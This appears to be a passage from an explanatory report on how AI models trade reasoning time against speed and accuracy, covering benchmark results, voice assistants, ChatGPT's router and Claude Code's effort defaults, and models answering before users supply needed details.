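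Average scores can also hide losses on individual tasks. On Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks for an agent at a computer's command line, GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks at xhigh effort that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved at high. Each task ran only once per level, and a follow-up with four runs suggested that chance could explain such reversals, which is a reason to repeat runs before blaming the higher setting. But a user normally gets one run, and paying for more effort doesn't guarantee that this run will succeed where a cheaper one would have.

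Models spend much of the extra time on tasks that don't need it. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every effort level, the highest level could cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Raising the effort level tended to increase the work on all tasks, rather than mainly on hard ones. How much this helps depends on how much room the model has to improve. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), where models had to identify the intended meaning of a word, going from the lowest to the highest effort raised GPT-5.5's score only from 95.0% to 95.6%, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained more than seven points. A designer with a strong model and an easy task should probably choose the fast setting.

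One way to avoid this waste is to start at low effort and retry at the highest level only if the answer fails a check. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and reduced its fees by 17%, compared with always using the highest tested effort. With the user's time included, the saving was 26%. Part of the higher success rate comes from having a second attempt, whatever its effort level. The method also needs a check that can detect failure, such as a software test. A health chatbot has no such check, because the patient's outcome is known too late. Asking the model to choose its effort level from the task description did not consistently work better than choosing at random.

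### When more thinking makes the answer worse

Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. Usually it only wastes time, but sometimes it leads a model to abandon a correct answer. On some tasks, accuracy falls steadily as reasoning gets longer, a pattern called inverse scaling.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. In one task, models had to count a few objects in a question that also contained irrelevant numbers. The question might mention an apple and an orange, add a probability about the variety of apple, and ask how many fruits there were. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to use the irrelevant details in their answers. OpenAI's models were less distracted, but tended to apply a familiar method when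 the question resembled a well-known problem. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to expose these failures, so their results show that longer reasoning can make answers worse, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

In tests from late 2026, the benefit of extra thinking time depended heavily on the model. *CaveBench* (2026) tested models on 200 physical reasoning questions, each of which required them to recover a sequence of six events. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 59.5% of the sequences right on its first answer at low effort, 67.0% at medium and 73.0% at high, a gain of about five points for each doubling of its output. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 14.0% at low effort to 20.5% at medium, then fell to 6.0% at high, where it used only about 9% more reasoning tokens than at medium. Such a small increase is unlikely to explain the whole fall, so the setting may also have changed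 how the model worked.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis for large companies, had similar results. GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in reasoning effort, gaining between 1.9 and 11.5 points from high to the next level. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max did slightly worse at high effort than at medium. Qwen can hold less text at once than the other models, and longer reasoning filled that space before the work was complete.

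Agents can run out of steps as well as space. In CLASHarness, higher effort harmed only Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose score fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. It repeated the same reasoning in loops and reached the 20-step limit in 92% of its failed rounds. A higher limit might help such a model, but breaking the loops would probably help more.

These failures need different responses. When irrelevant details mislead the model, the designer can remove them from the prompt. When the reasoning leaves too little room for the work, the designer can cap the reasoning or allow more room. When accuracy falls for no clear reason, the lower setting is the better choice even if speed doesn't matter. The designer can detect the last two failures only by testing the higher settings on the actual product, because a maker's published curve may come from tasks on which the model keeps improving.

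### Stopping once the answer has settled

A model may keep writing long after its answer has stopped changing. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a small maze, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. In the typical decision, the model settled on its final choice 49% of the way through its reasoning. Before settling, it changed its preference six times on average. Where the reasoning also stated a clear decision, the statement typically came 523 tokens after the preference had settled, which is about five seconds at 100 tokens a second.

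In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers could read a model's final choice on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from its internal activity well before the choice appeared in the text. When they cut the reasoning short, the model often gave the same answer it would have reached at the end.

The system should stop once further reasoning can't change the answer, but that moment is hard to recognise while the model is still working. Okcu and colleagues found the settling point in hindsight, by checking that no later change occurred. Software monitoring the model live can detect only that the model's preference has been steady for a while. Even in the last tenth of the reasoning, the preference changed at about one checkpoint in fifty.

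A settled answer can also be wrong. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small model yes-or-no arithmetic questions and measured its preference before it answered. The model got 84% of one type of question right. Its preference also settled early in eight cases where its final answer was wrong. A stable preference was therefore evidence of which answer the model would give, but not of whether that answer was correct.

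*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* states that stopping early improves accuracy only if the current answer is more likely to be right than the answer the model would eventually give. A monitor that predicts only the eventual answer's chance of being right can't make this comparison. Saving time can still justify a small loss of accuracy. Suppose the current answer has a 70% chance of being right, the final answer would have a 75% chance, and each second of delay counts as much as losing 0.1 percentage point of accuracy. The system should then stop if the rest of the reasoning would take more than 50 seconds.

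Several methods try to find the stopping point automatically. The crudest one stops every run at the same fraction of its length. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared this with a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity to detect when the model has settled on an answer. On every unfamiliar set of questions, the fixed cutoff lost more accuracy than the probe. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see this activity, so it has to rely on the model's output.

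Other methods interrupt the model for a trial answer and end its thinking when it is confident or when several trial answers agree. Confidence is a doubtful signal. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, particularly when wrong, and that longer reasoning makes this worse. Trial answers from the same run aren't independent evidence, so their agreement proves little. These methods may also save less time than they appear to. *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination* (2026) found that a model sometimes continues to reason in its visible answer after the software ends its thinking phase.

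A stricter approach uses test cases to set the stopping threshold so that the rate of harmful early stops stays below a chosen limit. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) distinguishes methods with this kind of statistical guarantee from those without it. Several methods based on jumps in confidence or repeated answers have no such guarantee. Even when a method has one, the limit normally applies to an average over cases like those in the test, so it gives little protection to an unusual patient or after the mix of patients has changed.

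The designer must also choose the right harm to limit. For the triage chatbot, a missed emergency carries a loss of 100 and a needless visit a loss of 5. Suppose that, in 1,000 conversations, the last ten seconds of reasoning catch two emergencies the chatbot would have missed but also send 20 people in needlessly. Stopping early would make 18 more answers correct, but it would add 200 to the loss from missed emergencies and remove only 100 from needless visits. At the earlier rate of 0.2 per patient per minute, the shorter wait would reduce the loss by another 33. Stopping early would therefore improve accuracy but increase the total loss by about 67. The chatbot could safely stop early when its settled answer is "go in" and keep checking when it is "stay at home".

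### Voice assistants and the one-second reply

Voice assistants have far less time to think. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* puts the ideal delay in a live conversation below half a second. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the conflict between deep reasoning and quick replies among the field's main obstacles.

The largest early measurement of this conflict was VERA, a set of 2,931 spoken questions. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted the questions from written tests of mathematics, science, web research, long documents and factual knowledge, and used them to compare 12 voice systems with text models. On competition mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-realtime got 6.1% right, while GPT-5 got 74.8% in text. Among the systems that began speaking within 1.5 seconds, the best averaged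 10.3% across the five subjects and the others averaged less than 2%.

A shortage of time doesn't fully explain these results. GPT-5 at low effort began its written answer after 4.5 seconds, and GPT-realtime began speaking after 2.7. Lin and colleagues also tested Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model, with and without a thinking mode. Thinking raised its delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, but its average score went from 1.7% to 1.5%. This is weak evidence about voice models in general, because a model that can barely do the tasks has little to gain from more time. It does show that a longer delay doesn't help if the model can't use the time well.

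Lin and colleagues suggest that speech is part of the problem. A text model can revise its reasoning before it shows an answer, whereas a voice model has to start talking and can't take back what it has said. The commercial voice systems tended to finish with a fluent wrong answer instead of giving up. Yet GPT-4o, an older text model that answers without long reasoning, got only 10.4% on the mathematics questions. This suggests that much of the gap came from whether a model reasons before answering, rather than whether it uses text or speech.

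VERA's text results also show that a single curve for mixed tasks can mislead. Raising GPT-5 from low to high effort increased its average score only from 51.7% to 54.0% and lengthened the wait for a first reply to 36 seconds. Its score on long documents rose by about ten points, but its mathematics score fell by eleven. An assistant that mostly answers questions about documents would need a different setting from a mathematics tutor.

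By December 2026, voice systems were doing very well on another test, Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists Google's Gemini 4 Live at 98.3%, with first audio after 0.39 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scores 71.8% at minimal effort and 96.6% at high. Big Bench Audio is much easier than VERA. Freeze-Omni, an open voice model, scores 33.4% on Big Bench Audio but averaged 0.7% on VERA. The newer figures show that a quick spoken reply can now include sound reasoning on moderately hard questions, but they don't show how these systems would do on competition mathematics.

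Higher effort also adds less delay than it did. In May 2026, *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported that GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds to begin speaking at minimal effort and 2.33 at high. The December leaderboard lists 1.12 and 1.14. A developer who rejected high effort in May because of the extra second should measure it again, since it raises the model's score by 25 points and now adds almost no delay before the first audio.

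However, the time to first audio is an incomplete measure of delay. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), developers can have GPT-Realtime-2 open with a phrase such as "let me check that". A user who hears this after one second may still wait several more seconds for the answer.

### One model talks while another reasons

A voice product can also divide the work between two models. Lin and colleagues built an early version, LiveAnswer, in which GPT-5 reasoned and a faster model turned its output into speech. It scored 59.1% on mathematics, far above every ordinary voice system but below GPT-5's 74.8% in text. Some of the loss occurred because the speaking model introduced contradictions and unsupported statements when it rephrased the reasoning. LiveAnswer was also slow. It took 10.5 seconds to start speaking, mostly because it first had to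 convert the question to text, and then about a minute to finish.

OpenAI brought this division of work to a mass-market product in July 2026. Its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or use a tool. When a question needs a web search or deeper reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a second model, continues the conversation, and includes the result when it arrives. This arrangement resembles the fast and slow threads in some game-playing agents. In the developer version, the developer chooses the second model and can match its depth to the job.

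The gains are largest on the hard questions. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1 at high effort scored 84.2% on GPQA, against 45.3% for OpenAI's previous voice mode. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, it scored 75.2% against 0.7%. VERA took its science and web questions from GPQA and BrowseComp, so delegation seems to have removed much of the weakness that VERA found there. OpenAI published no latency measurements with these scores, so they can't be plotted against response time.

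The December leaderboard provides some of this missing evidence. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort as the second model, GPT-Live-1 completed 74.5% of a set of customer-service tasks and began speaking after 1.34 seconds. With the cheaper Sol at low effort, it completed 59.3% and began after 1.24 seconds. Using Astra raised the completion rate by about 15 points but delayed the first audio by only a tenth of a second, because the stronger model does its thinking after the conversation has begun. GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort completed only 39.8%, though GPT-Live had extra instructions and a different simulated caller.

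This design fills the wait with conversation, so it matters what the first model says before the second has finished. The first model can safely acknowledge the question, explain that it is checking, or ask for a missing detail, because none of these commits the system to an answer, as a guess would. If a caller describes a sudden, severe headache and the first model says it is probably a migraine, the caller may hang up before the second model recommends an ambulance. The second model's careful reasoning then makes no difference, because the caller has already acted on a premature answer.

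Developers can reduce this risk by telling the voice model not to offer a diagnosis, a price or any other conclusion until the second model has returned one. They can also limit how much the voice model rephrases the second model's answer. The sample code in OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) instructs the second model to reply in two short spoken sentences. This leaves the voice model little to alter, but two sentences may not have room for an important warning. OpenAI also runs safety checks during the conversation that can redirect a reply or end the call, but they can't take back what the caller has already heard.

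## Choosing a default speed under commercial pressure

A developer who has measured how accuracy rises with thinking time still has to choose a default. The default matters more than the other options because most people never change it. OpenAI and Anthropic each changed the default thinking time of a popular product, then reversed the change. Both cases show that defaults strongly affect what people use, and that it is hard for a company to tell whether it chose the right one.

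### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and made it the default for everyone signed in to ChatGPT. Until then, users had picked from a long menu of models, and many could not tell which one suited their question. GPT-5 came with a router, software that selects a model to answer each message. According to Fortune (2025), the system switched to deeper reasoning when a question needed it. Other questions went to a faster, cheaper model. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the company trained the router on both measured correctness and users' behaviour, such as which answers they preferred and when they switched models by hand.

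The router greatly increased the use of reasoning. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that reasoning use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. The launch was heavily publicised, so curiosity may explain part of the rise. But a few free users were already using reasoning models before the launch, which means the option was available and nearly all free users had not chosen it.

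On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its low-cost plan. Their questions then went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* gave the reason as "to maximize choice". This explanation is weak because the same note said free users could "still" choose reasoning, so the change affected only people who made no choice. If manual selection fell back to its earlier level, at least six in seven of the free users who had been getting reasoning stopped getting it.

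The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises WIRED's original report, which gave other reasons for the rollback. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. A person familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. That claim rests on one unnamed source, and OpenAI changed other things in those months, including the model's personality. It is compatible with OpenAI's account, since people who dislike waiting may come back less often. But neither explanation establishes that the faster answers were good enough, because people who can't tell that a quick answer is wrong will probably prefer it too.

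Cost was another likely motive. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the change as a bet that people wouldn't notice. Reasoning can be expensive even when few answers use it. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 300 tokens and a reasoned one takes 3,000. If the share of reasoned answers rises from 1% to 7%, the average answer grows from 327 tokens to 489, so the company generates about 50% more text even though 93% of answers are still short.

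The router had also sent conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, and free users lost this protection. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety tests. This is the right kind of argument for removing thinking time, because it concerns how the fast model performs on the cases that had needed the slow one. OpenAI gave no similar evidence for the other difficult questions that the router had sent to reasoning models.

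### What ChatGPT does now

OpenAI continued to adjust how long ChatGPT thinks, and the main changes to its defaults after the launch all reduced the reasoning that happens without a request from the user:

| Date | Users | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Plus | Default thinking time falls from "Extended" to a new "Standard" level |
| December 2025 | Free and Go | Automatic switching to reasoning ends |
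| January and February 2026 | Paid | Standard thinking time falls twice |
| September 2026 | Plus and Pro | Automatic switching to reasoning ends |

In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI said it made the January cut because it had "observed users prefer faster responses", and attributed the smaller February cut to testing. The January update also shortened Extended thinking by mistake. People who select Extended have asked for more thought, so they should be among the most likely to notice if they get less. Even so, OpenAI took 25 days to restore the setting. It didn't explain how it found the error, so it is unclear whether users noticed first.

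As of November 2026, free and Go users get quick answers from Luna, a fast, low-cost model, and have to press a Think button to give it more time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Luna, although the release notes had announced a move to GPT-6 Luna in October. Plus subscribers can choose Medium or High thinking, and the more expensive Pro plans add Extra High. ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety reasons, and business customers have a setting that lets it think longer automatically. Most other users have to judge for themselves whether a question needs more thought, a decision OpenAI had built the router to make.

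### Claude Code's lower effort setting

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. In February 2026, Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code with the default reasoning effort set to high. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed to have frozen. These runs also used a disproportionate number of tokens. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

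Anthropic's own tests had supported the change to medium effort, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. It also avoided the occasional very long waits and let subscribers do more work before reaching their usage limits. Anthropic told users about the new default and explained the reasons for it in a message inside the product.

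Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to find, with startup notices, an on-screen effort selector and the return of "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting deeper thought, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7, after 34 days, Anthropic put the default back to high, and it later called the cut "the wrong tradeoff". Customers had said they would rather start with more intelligence and lower the effort themselves for simple tasks.

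A small average loss may have hidden a large one on difficult work. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy and go equally well at both levels, while the success rate on the tenth falls from 70% to 50%. The overall success rate drops by two percentage points, but a programmer who saves the tool for difficult problems sees failures rise from 30% to 50%. Anthropic didn't publish its results by difficulty, so this is only a possible explanation.

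Users had objected only to occasional very long runs, but Anthropic reduced the default effort for every task. It could instead have limited the longest runs or shown more clearly that the model was still working.

Most users kept medium effort, but that doesn't show they preferred it. Someone working at medium effort never sees the answer high effort would have produced, so they can't compare the two. Many people also take a default as the maker's recommendation. Some users were probably content, since the complaints came from those who minded enough to write. But most might have kept high effort just as readily if it had been the default, so the number of people who keep a default is very weak evidence of whether it is a good one.

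### Two smaller savings that went wrong

Anthropic made two further changes that spring to save time or text, and both made Claude Code worse. The first, on March 26, was to start deleting Claude's old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Anthropic normally keeps a temporary copy of a conversation, called a cache, so that the model can continue quickly and cheaply. After an hour's break the cache has expired and the model has to process the conversation again, so Anthropic deleted the reasoning to reduce the amount to process.

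The software was supposed to delete earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn of the session. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had made its previous changes, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change was meant to reduce cost and delay, but it probably increased both, because the deletions also stopped the cache from working properly. Anthropic believes this made people reach their usage limits sooner.

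Anthropic did not catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or use by its own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

The second change was a length limit. Opus 4.7, released on April 16, tends to write a lot, which Anthropic believes helps it on hard problems. Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. The company had seen no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. It then ran broader tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20. A model builds on its own earlier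 text, so text that seems unnecessary to the user may help the model do the task.

The three problems began at different times and affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback.

Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version customers have, and that it will run broad tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. It also promised a longer trial and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less intelligent. These measures should catch mistakes like the length limit. They would have done less to prevent the change in effort, because the company's tests had already detected a loss of intelligence at medium effort and it had judged the loss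 acceptable. To avoid that mistake, the company needed a better estimate of how much the loss would matter to users.

### Why delay is easier to see than a worse answer

Everyone notices a slow answer immediately, and a company can measure the delay automatically. Errors caused by answering too quickly affect fewer people, who may discover them weeks later or never. Commercial pressure therefore tends to favour speed even when nobody intends to reduce quality.

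Suppose a new default cuts every wait from 20 seconds to 5 but raises the share of wrong answers from 8% to 10%. Every user notices the shorter wait. If users notice a quarter of the errors, they see only one additional error in every 200 answers. A company that tracks complaints and return visits will probably conclude that the change was a success, even if the additional errors did more harm than the waiting.

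Experiments on web search in 2009 confirmed that people respond to very small delays. In *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, Jake Brutlag reported that some users made 0.2% to 0.6% fewer searches when Google delayed their results by 100 to 400 milliseconds. The effect of the longest delay grew from 0.44% in the first three weeks to 0.76% in the next three. Eric Schurman of Microsoft reported that a two-second delay on Bing reduced searches per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%. These small percentages matter to a very large company. ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, so 0.6% of their activity equals that of six million average users.

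In Google's and Bing's delay experiments, users got the same results later, so they gained nothing from the wait. A reasoning model may give a better answer when it takes longer. The experiments measured the harm from delay alone and covered delays of two seconds or less, so they can't show how people would respond to a better answer after 30 seconds.

People also mind waiting less when they can see work being done. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Ryan Buell and Michael Norton had participants use simulated travel and dating websites. Participants sometimes preferred a site that showed its work, such as by listing the places it was searching, to one that returned identical results instantly. A better progress display might therefore have addressed some of the complaints about Claude Code's frozen screen without reducing how much the model thought. But user satisfaction may be a misleading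 test of a default, because users who can see the reasoning may rate a slow answer higher even if it is no better.

The two companies may have ended up with opposite defaults partly because their users discover errors at different speeds. Programmers run the code and often learn within minutes that it fails. Claude Code's customers complained, and Anthropic restored the slower setting. OpenAI kept the faster setting for its free chatbot, whose users may never check an answer about a tax rule, for example. The products also differ in price and purpose, so this can't be the whole explanation. But it suggests that companies should be most suspicious of a popular fast default when users can't easily check the answers.

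### What customers pay for speed

OpenAI sells extra reasoning and extra speed separately. On September 29, 2026, it introduced Pro 500, a $500-a-month plan that includes Ultrafast, a faster service tier for GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers on the $100 and $200 Pro plans can't unlock Ultrafast by buying credits. Pro 500 also has the highest usage allowance of the three plans, so the $300 difference between it and the $200 plan covers more usage as well as faster service.

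Ultrafast runs the same model faster, whereas the free plan is fast because it uses a smaller model that does little reasoning by default. Customers with enough money for Ultrafast can therefore avoid much of the tradeoff between speed and reasoning, while free users who want more reasoning have to wait for it.

The way a customer pays also affects how long the company wants its model to think. OpenAI generally charges the same price per token at every reasoning level of a model, so when a customer pays by the token, longer reasoning raises OpenAI's revenue as well as its costs. On a free plan, longer reasoning raises only costs, as it does on a flat monthly plan until the subscriber reaches a usage limit and buys more. OpenAI also began testing advertisements on the free and Go plans in February 2026, which gives it another reason to want frequent visits from those users. The incentive to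 shorten thinking is therefore strongest on the free plan, where people are probably least likely to look for the setting.

Metered pricing can produce the opposite mistake, because a company that earns more from each additional token has less reason to stop a model that has already found the answer. Customers who pay by the token should test whether a default that uses fewer tokens would serve them just as well.

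### When a fast default is right

Many requests need little thought. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether it will rain on their bicycle ride after work. The model needs a current forecast, and a minute of reasoning would add almost nothing.

Fast models also improve. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, responses with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default, and 68% less common with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. On this test, replacing GPT-5.5 Instant with Luna helped free users far more than moving them from Luna to Sol would have. The figures don't show how many of Luna's remaining errors extra thinking would have removed, which is what someone choosing its default effort needs to know.

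A cheaper default can also give people more access. In June 2026, free users could send a limited number of messages to GPT-5.5 every five hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. When Luna became their default in August, OpenAI gave them unlimited text chats. For someone who would otherwise have run out of messages, the alternative to a quick answer was a weaker model or a wait of several hours.

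Whether a fast default is right depends on how many requests are hard, and on who identifies them. Suppose 5% of requests are hard, and 20 seconds of reasoning raises accuracy on those by 20 percentage points but doesn't help with the rest. As in the earlier example, each second of waiting is as bad as losing 0.1 point of accuracy. The table compares four policies, with the effects averaged over all requests:

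| Policy | Requests that get reasoning | Accuracy gained | Loss from waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answers only | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning for every request | 100% | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Users ask for reasoning on 1% of requests, all hard | 1% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Router finds half the hard requests and sends as many easy ones by mistake | 5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Reasoning on every request is the worst policy here because most of the waiting doesn't improve the answer. A mediocre router does better than leaving the choice to users, even though users in this example never turn on reasoning unnecessarily. But if a wrong answer to a hard question mattered ten times as much, reasoning on every request would have the highest net gain, at 8, compared with 4.9 for the router and about 2 for manual choice, because the router would miss too many important cases. A general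 chatbot and a tool for checking drug doses may therefore need different defaults, even if they run on the same model.

ChatGPT's "Answer now" button cuts the model's thinking short. It is useful when the router has sent an easy question to a slow model, so The Decoder goes too far in advising anyone who wants quality to avoid it. But the user can't see whether the model has finished the important part of its work, so the button is a poor safeguard for questions where an error would be serious. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has offered another compromise by starting its answer while it continues to think or search, then adding what it finds. This helps people who stay to read the additions.

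### Choosing and testing a default

A team can use the following procedure to set a default or to check one that already exists.

1. Sort a sample of real requests by type, and estimate for each type how much harm a wrong answer does and how soon the user would discover it. If the types differ widely, give them separate defaults.

2. Measure accuracy and response time on these requests at every effort level. Compare the results for hard and high-stakes requests separately, since a small average loss can come entirely from them.

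3. Try to make the wait more tolerable before reducing the thinking. The team can show progress, pay for faster service or limit the rare runs that go on far too long. It should then test any such limit as carefully as a change in effort.

4. Decide in advance how much accuracy the team would give up for the time saved, with a stricter limit for serious errors. Check enough answers to detect a loss of that size. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 8% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 3,200 checked answers at each setting.

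5. Release the new default to a random group of users, and keep a similar group on the old one for several weeks. Make one change at a time, so that a decline has an identifiable cause. Anthropic made three changes in about six weeks, and their combined effects were hard to tell apart.

6. Measure checked accuracy, repeated questions and requests to undo work, as well as speed and return visits. Don't count people who leave the setting alone as people who prefer it. To learn what users want, show some of them answers from both settings without labels, along with the time each one took, and ask which they would choose.

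7. Tell users what has changed and how to change it back, and name someone with the authority to reverse the decision if errors pass the agreed limit. Repeat the test for every new model, because thinking times, as OpenAI warns, aren't directly comparable from one model to the next.

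## Getting a system to ask before it answers

Giving a model more time by default doesn't supply a fact that the user left out, such as the country in a question about tax. The model has to ask for it, look it up or say that it can't answer yet. But models often make an assumption and answer anyway.

### When a request arrives in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured how models perform when users supply details gradually. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces that together contained the same information. One was an arithmetic problem about a boy called Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the other facts one message at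 a time.

A second language model played the user. It revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn and chose whichever best fitted the conversation, so a model that asked about melting would normally get that fact next. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction. The tasks were writing Python code, database queries and software commands, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents.

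On average, models scored 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces over several messages. The rewording explains little of the drop, because models kept about 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces as a list in one message. The models were not much less capable, since their best runs scored only 16% lower, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

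A model that answers early has to invent the missing details, and it then tends to build on them. In the snowball problem, it might assume that nothing melts and answer three hours. When the user mentions the melting, the model should discard that answer, but Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on their earlier attempts. Extra reasoning didn't prevent this. The performance of the two reasoning models they tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, fell about as much as that of the others. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

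Models did better when they gave their first answer later. The average score was 30.9 when the first answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and it rose to 40.5, 51.7, 60.4 and 64.4 with each successive fifth.

This comparison is observational, because Laban and colleagues sorted finished conversations by when the first answer came rather than making some models wait. Models may have waited more often on easier problems. The comparison also covers only coding and arithmetic, because on the other four tasks the models usually answered on the first turn. Finally, each conversation ended with the first correct answer, so if the researchers measured progress against the turns that actually took place, some correct answers would have counted as late only because nothing followed them.

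The scoring favoured early answers. The later conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), explains that each conversation received the score of its best attempt. A model that started answering early therefore had more chances to be right and no direct penalty for being wrong. Early answerers' low scores are good evidence that something went wrong in those conversations, but the 33.5-point gap is a poor estimate of what a model would gain by waiting.

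Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's information. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the details came in pieces, 65.3 when all the earlier details were repeated at every turn, and 76.6 when everything was restated once at the end. It scored 90.9 when given the same list in a fresh conversation. The model had the same facts in the last two cases, so the earlier exchange itself seems to have caused much of the remaining loss. A product can avoid some of this loss by summarising what the user has said and giving only the summary to a fresh copy of the model.

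### How newer models do

When Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026). On Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%.

A later test separates missing details from other changes during a conversation. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, had simulated users reveal details gradually, correct things they had said, or switch to a related task. They scored only the final answer. These are the results for GPT-5.5, in percent:

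| Task | Everything at once | Details revealed over three turns | Details, corrections and task switches over seven turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 96.0 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80 | 76 | 71 |
| Difficult document searches | 65 | 46 | 57 |
| Software repair | 86 | 80 | 80 |

Gradual disclosure alone did little harm in arithmetic, but it lowered scores by 19 points in document search. Tack and colleagues suggest that results from earlier tool calls can distract a model, which may be why starting a search too soon does lasting damage. The search test had only 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, and the more complicated conversations may have scored higher on it by chance.

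On arithmetic problems, a change of task was much harder to handle than a missing detail. Two changes lowered GPT-5.5's score from 99.0% to 87.5%. A clarifying question might not help here, because the user has already said what they want. Restating the current request works better. On database queries, doing so raised GPT-5.5's score after task changes from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request came in a single complete message.

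*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that retrieve documents before answering and found that retrieval didn't remove the problem. Some systems lost accuracy as soon as the researchers reworded a question as conversational clues. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-message accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the model and the task, so developers should test their actual product on some real requests split into pieces.

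### Why agreement between runs is not enough

A developer might try to catch hasty answers by running the same request several times. If the runs agree, the system answers, and if they diverge, it gathers more information. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, examined a version of this idea that compares the model's internal activity across runs. They gave 100 questions that required searching for documents to an agent using Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, and ran each question ten times. They recorded the model's internal activity at the fourth step of each run, then measured how similar it was across the ten runs.

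Runs that looked alike on an internal measure at step four later varied less in length. The correlation was modest, at −0.35, and disappeared on the harder questions. Much of it arose because the runs had read the same documents. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the retrieved text, the measure no longer predicted how much the runs would vary.

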